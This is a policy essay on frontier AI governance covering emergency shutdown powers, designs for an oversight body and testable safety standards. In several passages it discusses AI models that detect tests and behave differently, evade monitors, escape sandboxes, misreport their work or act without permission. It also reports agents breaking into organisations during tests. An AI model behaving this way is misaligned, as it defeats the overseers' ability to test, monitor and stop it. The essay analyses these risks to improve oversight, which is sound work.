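Legal authority to order a shutdown doesn't guarantee that an official will use it in time. After the second 737 MAX crash on March 10, 2019, China grounded the aircraft on March 11 and the EU on March 12, while the FAA waited until March 13 for evidence linking the two crashes. The FAA could have acted at any time, and it had years of technical data on the aircraft. A homeland security secretary with no inspectors at an AI developer would have less information and might well wait longer.

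Asking a judge first adds to the delay. If the judge took four hours to decide, the agents would have time for about a million more actions, at the rate of 70 a second assumed earlier for the July attack. A court could cut the decision time to less than an hour by keeping a trained judge on call, but someone would still have to assemble the evidence.

Emergency powers are also easy to abuse. The government has used Section 202(c) to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan running, although state and federal regulators had determined that the grid did not need it. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) argues that the evidence for an emergency was weak from the start. The June order raised similar suspicions. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities, and that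 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, then in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. This doesn't prove a political motive, but the order ended before any court had tested the government's stated reason. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the same concern about Lieu and Moran's bill, since the administration in office would decide when to use the shutdown power.

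A mistaken order can also hurt customers who depend on the model, and the Kill Switch Act directs the secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model or moving its users to an earlier version. Before writing an order, an official should ask the developer what it can do. Anthropic, for example, had no way to cut off only its foreign users.

A short emergency order followed by prompt court review is better than requiring a judge's approval in advance or allowing an order with no end date. An official could stop a system at once on reasonable evidence of imminent danger, but the order would expire after seven days unless a judge extended it. The company could ask for a hearing within 48 hours, and the government would have to prove its case. In a real emergency, the system would stop as quickly as it would under the Kill Switch Act. If the alarm were false or the motive political,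 the company and its customers would bear the loss for a week at most, because the government would need evidence to extend the order.

Under this rule, the June order would have expired on June 19 unless Commerce had shown a judge what the trusted partner found. Either Anthropic's customers could have had the models back 11 days sooner, or the public would have learned that a judge had examined the danger and thought it serious.

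A time limit doesn't work if the official can issue the same order again. Section 202(c) orders like those used at Campbell last at most 90 days, but the Energy Department has kept renewing them. The law should require new evidence for a second order. The judge also needs a technical adviser who works for neither side and can examine the model. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and few could assess a disputed jailbreak in a week.

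## Choosing the kind of oversight body

An official who can order a shutdown also needs an institution that knows the developer well enough to tell a real danger from a false alarm. Politicians, executives and scholars have proposed five main forms for this institution. They differ in who appoints its leaders, who can dismiss them, who funds it and whom it can compel.

### The proposals

The NRC is the obvious American model for an independent commission. The president appoints its five commissioners for staggered five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a similar body for AI that could investigate companies, demand regular reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama,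 is undecided on whether the commission should license developers and whether developers should pay for the commission.

An executive agency usually has a single head, who answers to the president. The FRONTIER Act would create a small one inside the Commerce Department. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the commerce secretary appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would set minimum rules for developers' safety frameworks, receive incident reports, and license private firms to assess the largest developers at least every six months. The bill therefore combines an agency with private regulators. Developers that break the reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic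 sponsors.

Australia's proposed regulator is also a public body with powers of its own. iTnews reports that the regulator would get its technical expertise from the existing Australian AI Safety Institute, and that every frontier company operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of its models.

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for an industry at the industry's expense, under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a similar Frontier AI Standards Body that would regulate his own company. Developers would submit models for review before release. This would be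 voluntary at first, but models would later have to pass before they could be deployed in the US.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In July it was still unclear who would fund that body or what tests it would run. Thomas (2026) provides much of the missing detail in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. He would give independent governors a small majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

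The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued for "regulatory markets", in which a government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require each developer to hire one. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license such bodies. Developers they certified would have had a defence against some lawsuits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary pledge that President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on September 29. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Tam's *United States* counts it among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards the administration has largely favoured.

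| Form | Who appoints | Who pays | Whom it can compel | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commission, as Sunstein proposes | President and Senate, if it follows the NRC | Congress, or possibly AI companies | Any AI company the law covers | President |
| Executive agency, as in the FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Mostly Congress, with a narrow registration fee | Frontier developers, though only the secretary can stop a model | Commerce secretary |
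| Self-regulatory organisation, in Thomas's version | The board, with a veto for the supervising agency | A levy on computing providers | All frontier developers, including foreign ones, which get no vote or board seat | The board |
| Licensed private regulators | Their owners | The developers that hire them | Their clients, under threat of a bad report | Their owners, though the government can revoke the licence |
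| Voluntary pledge | The companies | The companies | Nobody | The companies |

### Independence from the industry

Critics thought the Atomic Energy Commission put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating it. At hearings that began in 1972, several experts from its own staff and laboratories said they doubted that the emergency cooling systems it had accepted would work. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

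The FAA had both duties for much longer, because its founding law required it to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the promotional duty only in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. The change made it clear that safety came first, but it didn't end the agency's closeness to manufacturers, as the 737 MAX later showed.

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the two, and some retired into jobs at power companies. From 2006 the regulator and Tokyo Electric Power knew that a large enough tsunami could cut off all electricity at Fukushima Daiichi, but the regulator didn't make the company act. After the 2011 disaster there, a parliamentary commission blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead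 of the public. In 2012 Japan moved regulation to a new body outside the ministry and restricted its staff from returning to agencies that promote nuclear power.

The FRONTIER Act would put its AI office in the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business. Thomas says Commerce leans towards industry, but he would still build a supervisor there because it already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests AI models. The bill also counts a model's risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it. Officials would have to weigh those benefits against the danger while working in a department that promotes them, a position uncomfortably close to that of the Atomic Energy Commission before 1974.

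### Independence from the president

Commissioners' fixed terms used to protect them from politicians too, because the president could dismiss them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a Federal Trade Commission member whom President Trump had fired, the Supreme Court ended that protection for most agencies, but not for the Federal Reserve. Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

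Sunstein thinks Congress probably can no longer create an independent AI commission. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. The ruling removes much of a commission's advantage over an ordinary agency. But five members still have to debate a decision and can publish their dissents, and a president who wants a particular decision may have to fire several people in public.

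Thomas concludes that independence now has to come from a private board, which the president can't dismiss. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This is the strongest argument for a self-regulatory organisation since the ruling, but the board's independence would be limited because the president would still control the supervising agency, which can reject its rules. Insulating the board from the president also insulates it from voters. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of the idea, notes that the same outlet had argued a year earlier for abolishing such bodies as an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

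### Who pays

The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and each operating reactor pays roughly $5 million a year. The fees go to the Treasury, and Congress decides how much the NRC may spend. A plant's owner therefore can't punish the agency for a strict inspection by withholding fees.

FINRA collects money directly from its thousands of members, but a frontier AI body might have only six. If they shared a budget of $300 million equally, each would pay $50 million, and one company's departure from a voluntary scheme would cost the body a sixth of its income. Thomas would avoid this by charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. The law would set upper and lower limits on the levy, so neither the industry nor the body could change it at will.

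Letting a company choose who judges it is dangerous. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, call this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

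The FRONTIER Act has this weakness, because each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier. The bill tries to compensate by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry and to disclose their funding. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury, so victims would have little legal recourse against a verifier that was merely careless.

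The government could instead assign a verifier to each developer. The US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law only ordered a study. Industry money seems acceptable for an AI body as long as companies can't choose the recipient, set the amount or stop paying.

### Pay, expertise and the revolving door

Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. The standard federal pay scale is capped just below $200,000. Congress has allowed the SEC and some other financial regulators to pay more, but still far less than $1 million.

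The FRONTIER Act would make hiring harder still. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's job in a single line of its definitions, with no budget and no special hiring powers. An earlier draft would have given these duties to CAISI, along with $100 million a year for three years and authority to pay technical experts above the usual scale. At Thomas's figure of $1 million per engineer, $100 million would hire 100 engineers and leave nothing for computing power, lawyers or inspectors. The new office would also have to write its main regulations within 180 days, while it was still hiring.

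High salaries wouldn't solve every staffing problem. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. Although it is reasonable to worry about a regulator's loyalty to a former employer, most people who understand frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, and a body that rejects them all will depend on what developers tell it.

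It seems better to restrict where staff go next than where they come from. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason to assess it leniently, but one who recently left it may know exactly where to look for problems. A body could bar evaluators from joining any company they had assessed until a year after they leave the body. Many would refuse to sign unless it paid them for that year, which could cost another $1 million each. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession with stable careers and its own scholarships, which would cost less per person but take years.

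Thomas would let developers lend engineers to the committees that draft the rules, while permanent staff who report to the board do the testing and audits. The engineers would bring current knowledge, but someone independent would have to check each draft for rules that favor their employers.

### Findings that would help an attacker

If evaluators found that a model could break into hospital networks, their report might help someone else do it. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset. A body with early access to every developer's models would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

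Classifying too many findings would turn the oversight body into an arm of the intelligence agencies that the public couldn't check. But if the body avoided sensitive topics, the US might learn about a dangerous ability from an adversary. Nguyen and colleagues recommend agreeing on three tiers of disclosure before the first sensitive finding: public ratings, confidential reports to the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. The NRC similarly publishes its safety inspection reports but withholds details of security weaknesses.

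The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests and lets developers redact the versions they publish. Developers must describe and justify each redaction, and the Under Secretary can review any that another official considers excessive. This is a sensible compromise if the Under Secretary has enough staff to read the original reports.

Secrecy also affects who can run the body. Thomas doubts that the SEC could supervise tests for cyber or biological threats, because it lacks the technical expertise and the systems for handling classified work. A private body would face the same problem and would need government clearance for many of its staff.

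### The Council on Foreign Relations design

Nguyen and colleagues think that the choice of institutional form "was never the hard part". Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so two of the three have worked inside agencies that would be involved. They identify five unresolved questions about an AI version of FINRA:

- How can the body stay independent if the industry funds it? Even a board with a public majority can drift as its public members acquire conflicts of interest.
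- How should it handle findings that matter to national security?
- Why should the public or allied governments accept its judgements, particularly if it ignores jobs, privacy and inequality?
- How will it get guaranteed access to models, and people able to test them? Companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time.
- How can it measure safety when tests go out of date quickly and the models keep changing?

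They would separate three jobs that most proposals give to one body. One group would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without funding from AI companies. A second would build shared testing tools, which the companies could pay for through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. A third would evaluate the models, and might combine RAND's experience of classified research with the civil-rights expertise of a group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

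The main attraction of using separate groups is that a developer that paid for the testing tools would have little influence over the definition of a pass. The groups could also catch each other's mistakes. For example, if an evaluator kept passing models that later caused trouble, the group that wrote the definition would have less reason to defend the result.

The design has two gaps. The first is that it doesn't identify who would supply the neutral money, and Thomas considers congressional funding unstable. A compulsory fee that passes through the Treasury, as the NRC's does, might be neutral enough, although the design's rule against industry money seems to exclude it. The second gap is that none of the three groups could force a developer to do anything. Multi-year agreements would tie companies' funding and access together, including access to models used only internally. That is better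 than access one release at a time, but a company could still refuse to sign, so some public authority would have to make participation compulsory.

### The case for and against each form

A commission offers continuity and open disagreement, which are useful when experts differ as much as they do about AI, but it would take the longest to create. Thomas calls a new independent agency the "cleanest slate" but the hardest to get through Congress, and it could take years to start work. Even then, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could quickly replace its members.

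An agency inside an existing department could start sooner, and the public would know whom to blame. But its legal powers would have little effect without staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a short-staffed agency would barely delay releases. The FRONTIER Act has a different weakness. Its Under Secretary would know most about the models, but the commerce secretary would decide on emergency orders and need only consult the Under Secretary. The Commerce Department also issued the unexplained order against Anthropic in June.

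Self-regulation avoids the pay problem and can update its rules quickly. It also has a good record in nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and gives it a confidential grade that affects its insurance costs. Companies accepted this because an accident at one plant could close every plant. The institute works alongside the NRC rather than replacing it, which is consistent with Steele's (2026) argument in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulation can be only one part of AI regulation.

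FINRA's own record is less encouraging. Kahn reports that a former enforcement chief thought its fines were too low, and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them periodically than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy that advises securities litigators identified at least 13 that qualified. To counter leniency, Thomas proposes a supervising agency that can demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry's is inadequate. Hassabis's reviews also come just before release, so they would have missed the main model in the July attack.

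The Cato Institute raises a constitutional objection that may be harder to fix. Congress can't give a private body coercive power without government supervision, and in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* an appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expelling an AI developer or blocking its model could cost billions of dollars, so courts would probably want at least as much supervision. Each added review makes the body slower and more like the agency it was meant to improve on. Cato proposes several specialised private evaluators, each under an existing agency, and would leave penalties and suspensions to the government. That division of power is sound, but splitting evaluators by subject could let some cases go unexamined. In July a failure to control AI agents led to a cyberattack, and the evaluators for each subject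 could have left the case to one another.

One self-regulatory body has already acted without waiting for Congress. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, which writes rules for the companies that list on it, has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards would require an annual independent examination and public reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock market listings in July, but either could avoid these rules by listing on another exchange.

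Licensed private regulators could compete to develop better tests, and the government could drop a bad one without shutting down the whole system. But they would also compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to win it might be to scrutinise developers less. To counter this, Hadfield proposes that the government judge private regulators by results and revoke the licences of those that fall short. This works well where failures are frequent enough to measure. For a catastrophe that may happen once or never, a lax regulator and a strict one could have identical records for years.

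A voluntary pledge can take effect the day companies sign it, and it can test ideas that a law might later require. But a careful company still loses ground to a careless one. An early Lawfare article arguing for self-regulation under federal supervision treats this collective action problem as the core of AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic argument for starting voluntarily but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. Federal policy doesn't provide one. The June executive order set up voluntary model-sharing with federal evaluators and, as Koonin notes, expressly rules out the order's use as authority for mandatory licensing.

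States may try to fill the gap. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18 California published legislative recommendations that include safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers for the state. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from passing new laws on several of these subjects, which would be a bad trade if the federal office had no budget.

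The most promising arrangement is a public agency that can demand access and order a stop, with private evaluators doing much of the testing. The agency would assign the evaluators and pay them from a compulsory levy. Australia's plan similarly separates enforcement from technical work. The FRONTIER Act could create this arrangement if it were amended to provide a Senate-confirmed head, an adequate budget with freedom to set pay, and verifiers that the developer doesn't choose.

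The shortage of evaluators would remain. If only two firms were good enough to license, the agency would hesitate to punish either, since losing one would leave the other to assess every developer. The agency would therefore need enough testers of its own to take over an assessment when a private firm fails.

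## Setting a safety standard that can be tested

To make "safe enough" testable, a regulator has to name a bad event, limit how often it may happen, and decide what evidence would show that a system stays within the limit. Nuclear and aviation regulators have done this with numbers. AI developers can't yet do the same, so they mostly rely on written arguments and limits on a model's abilities.

### The limits in nuclear power and aviation

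The NRC's 1986 policy statement on safety goals says that, for someone living near a nuclear plant, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Those other accidents killed about one American in 2,000 each year, so the limit came to about one in 2 million a year. The statement sets the same 0.1 per cent limit for cancer deaths.

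Nobody can observe a risk of one in 2 million at a single plant, so the NRC works with a goal for the reactor itself. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The US has about 95 reactors, so at that rate it would have one such event roughly every century. The NRC doesn't close a plant merely for missing the goal, and uses it mainly to judge whether a new rule or a change to a plant is worthwhile.

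The FAA sets a limit for each way an aircraft's systems can fail. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as about one in a billion flight hours. European guidance uses the same figure and explains its origin. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they started from one in 10 million. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided by 100.

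### Fault trees and defence in depth

Engineers can't test an airliner for a billion hours, so they use a fault tree to calculate how likely a bad event is. They put the event at the top and work down through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, until they reach parts whose failure rates they know.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses power from the grid once in 30 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails one time in 50. If the generators fail independently, both will fail one time in 2,500, and the plant will lose all power once in 75,000 years. These figures are illustrative. Analysts get real ones from operating records, pooling results from many plants that each test their generators about once a month. They then connect hundreds of such failure trees to estimate how often the core would be damaged.

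The calculation's weakness is that it assumes the generators fail independently. If both draw on one fuel tank, and bad fuel disables both one time in 1,000, the plant will lose all power about once in 21,000 years, 3.5 times as often as if the failures were independent. At Fukushima the tsunami flooded nearly all the generators at once. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, five reactor cores have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is a little unfair to the NRC, which regulated only Three Mile Island, but it is a good reason not to rely on the calculation alone.

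Regulators therefore also require defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that don't depend on the estimate being right. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The NRC won't let a plant remove such a barrier just because the plant's calculated risk is low. The FAA forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

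AI developers can copy this part without having any figures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers that include sandboxes (isolated environments for running agents), monitoring, and training the model to behave as intended. The company relies on sandboxes and monitoring most heavily during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. But one problem may weaken several layers, as bad fuel can affect two generators. Monitors work better when a model writes its intentions into its reasoning, and tests of its behaviour probably do too. If the model stopped doing so, both could become less effective.

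### Why AI has no comparable figure

A fault tree needs parts with known failure rates, and an AI model has no such parts. Its abilities are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can test separately. Developers also replace their models every few months, so each model has little time to build up an operating record.

Aviation has a similar problem with ordinary software. Software doesn't wear out, and the same mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, so the FAA doesn't ask for its failure rate. The agency instead accepts DO-178C, a standard that requires more rigorous development the more harm an error could do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends the standard's documentation and outside checks as a model for AI. The record-keeping would transfer well, but DO-178C also has engineers trace each piece of code to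 a written requirement, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

A developer can still run the whole model many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The earlier discussion of tests before a restart used this same 95 per cent limit, known as the rule of three.

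After 10,000 clean runs, the model could still have a failure rate of three in 10,000. For a popular service that handles a million runs a day, that would mean up to 300 failures daily. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million clean runs, and to lower it to one a year, more than a billion. A single failure among the 10,000 runs would raise the limit from 300 a day to about 470.

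Even these limits hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the developer ran 50 tasks 200 times each, and failures depend mostly on the task, the test is closer to 50 independent trials than to 10,000.

The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests for years because their software detected the test, and on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Suppose a model detects nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean runs are then evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on failures rises to 3,000 a day. If it detects every test, the clean runs set no upper limit.

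The task matters just as much. Anthropic's review of 141,000 test runs found break-ins at three organisations, or about one per 47,000 runs. This is one of the few public figures that includes the number of runs, but the break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests with a faulty setup, so it is almost no help in estimating how often the same models would misbehave while sorting invoices. Malicious users are a further problem because they don't choose requests at random. A determined attacker may need only an afternoon to find a weakness that random testing would hit once in a million runs.

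### Capability thresholds and required safeguards

Developers can't measure how often a model will do harm, so they try to establish what it can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add specified safeguards. If a model can't break into a well-defended network, it doesn't need safeguards against doing so, and developers don't need to know how often it would try.

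METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examined the published policies of twelve companies in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven called for evaluations that bring out the model's full abilities. This is a serious gap, because an evaluation that misses some of those abilities can make a dangerous model look harmless.

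OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. In August 2026 the company decided that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI extended monitoring to all Astra work that involved tools and kept a significant number of jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. The threshold therefore changed what the company did before it was certain that the model had crossed it.

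The safeguards are harder to check than the trigger. OpenAI's framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership decides whether they do. A regulator could replace that phrase with a test that a developer can fail, such as one requiring a successful stop in every drill and no escape during two weeks of attacks by the developer's strongest model.

Thresholds also miss dangers that don't depend on ability. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the reasons: the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Neither fault is a new ability, so a rule based only on abilities would have allowed the release. The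 EU's code of practice partly addresses this by letting developers include a model's propensities (what it tends to do) when they define levels of risk.

### A worked safety case

Ortega's reporting rule relies on a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer makes a claim, supports it with evidence, and answers the best objections to it. A safety case can combine evidence about ability, behaviour and safeguards. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). British regulators have required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms for decades.

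Suppose Brackwater AI wants to start a large training run and claims that its agents won't harm anyone outside the company. It could divide this claim into four smaller ones. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Rebuttal | Brackwater's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | Its strongest model attacked the sandbox for two weeks and failed | Training will produce a stronger model than the attacker | Repeat the attack with each new checkpoint, and stop the run if one gets out |
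| Monitors would catch an attempt | They caught all 300 attempts that staff planted | Up to 1 per cent could still slip past, and real attempts may look different | Have an outside team design 300 more |
| Staff can stop the run within 15 minutes | The slowest of six drills took 11 minutes | All six took place on weekdays | Hold a weekend drill before starting |
| Agents won't try to get out | 10,000 clean test runs | In some transcripts the agents mention being in a test | None yet |

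The rebuttal column is the most valuable part because it shows a reviewer where to look. Brackwater has no answer to the last rebuttal, so the reviewer should ignore the claim it challenges and ask whether the other three are strong enough alone. They might be, if the company stops when a checkpoint gets out. Each of the three also has a result that would disprove it. For example, if the weekend drill takes 40 minutes, the third claim is false and the run shouldn't start.

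Real cases would have many more claims. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four that Apollo Research is examining about OpenAI's models: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests don't bring it out, the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third concerns past behavior, so investigators can check it against logs. The fourth is much harder to prove, because nobody can count the subversive reasoning that monitors missed.

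Safety cases have failed badly in other fields. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. An official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. An AI developer that has already bought the chips for a training run will be tempted to do the same. One precaution is to have someone who doesn't work on the run write the rebuttals to its safety case.

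### OpenAI's proposal

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

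The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says the technical guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding agents that complete a task by cheating. They should attack their own sandboxes with checkpoints from the training run and store transcripts where no one can alter them. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model that earns points for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set a level at which further work must stop. That level is the closest of these measures to a testable standard, and it addresses the problem that most undermines the rule of three.

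Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This is a good way to make researchers care about the safety case, but everyone with a veto would still work for the company that wants the run to go ahead.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal use or release. OpenAI has since made some of them compulsory for itself. Raj reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. Zvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks they would put developers "miles ahead" of where they are if OpenAI carried them out in full. That seems fair, but the guidelines mostly describe good practice. A reviewer can confirm that a developer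 tested its sandbox by attacking it and still not know how much risk remains or whether it is acceptable.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so someone must decide what risk is unacceptable. At present, developers make that decision. Because developers receive most of the profit from a risky training run while outsiders bear much of the possible harm, developers have a reason to accept more risk than the public would.

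A legislature could instead use the NRC's method. About 200,000 Americans die in accidents each year, and 0.1 per cent of that is 200, so the legislature could decide that frontier AI should cause no more than 200 deaths a year on average. A disaster that killed 20,000 people once a century would fit within that limit, but most people would probably find it worse than the same number of deaths spread over 100 years. The legislature would therefore need a separate, much lower limit for catastrophes.

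No test could show that a developer met either limit, but the regulator could count smaller events that come before a disaster. Since 1979 the NRC has studied "precursors", events that removed part of a plant's protection without damaging the core. An AI regulator could limit how many times agents contact outsiders without permission per million hours of agent work. Developers would have to publish those hours, which they mostly don't do now. They could lower their count by monitoring less carefully, so the regulator would need to stage some unauthorized contacts and check that the monitors caught them.

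AI companies disagree about who should set safety standards. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, a question that OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says "society must answer". But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives governments no specific role. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi. The companies should help design the tests because they know best what a test can measure. But an elected legislature has a much better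 claim to decide how much danger the public should accept, because that is not a technical question.

### Putting a threshold into law

A legal threshold needs a measurement that both sides will accept. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check the operation count, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do, since better methods produce a more capable model with the same computing power.

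Tests of ability are more relevant but go out of date. Nguyen and colleagues point out that benchmarks saturate, that nobody reports the uncertainty in their results, and that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 per cent on a hacking test. In the first year, a low score would be fair evidence that a model was harmless. Once every new model scored 95 per cent, the test couldn't separate a model that hacks like a competent student from one that could disable a power grid. The EU's code of practice, as quoted by METR, partly remedies this by requiring developers to define at least one level of risk that the model hasn't reached yet, so that they have to think about the next danger before a model gets there.

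On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measurement, called perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Perplexity has no pass mark that every model eventually reaches, so it should saturate more slowly than a test does. Under the proposal, developers wouldn't let a model's perplexity fall below a set level until they had better ways of understanding and monitoring their models.

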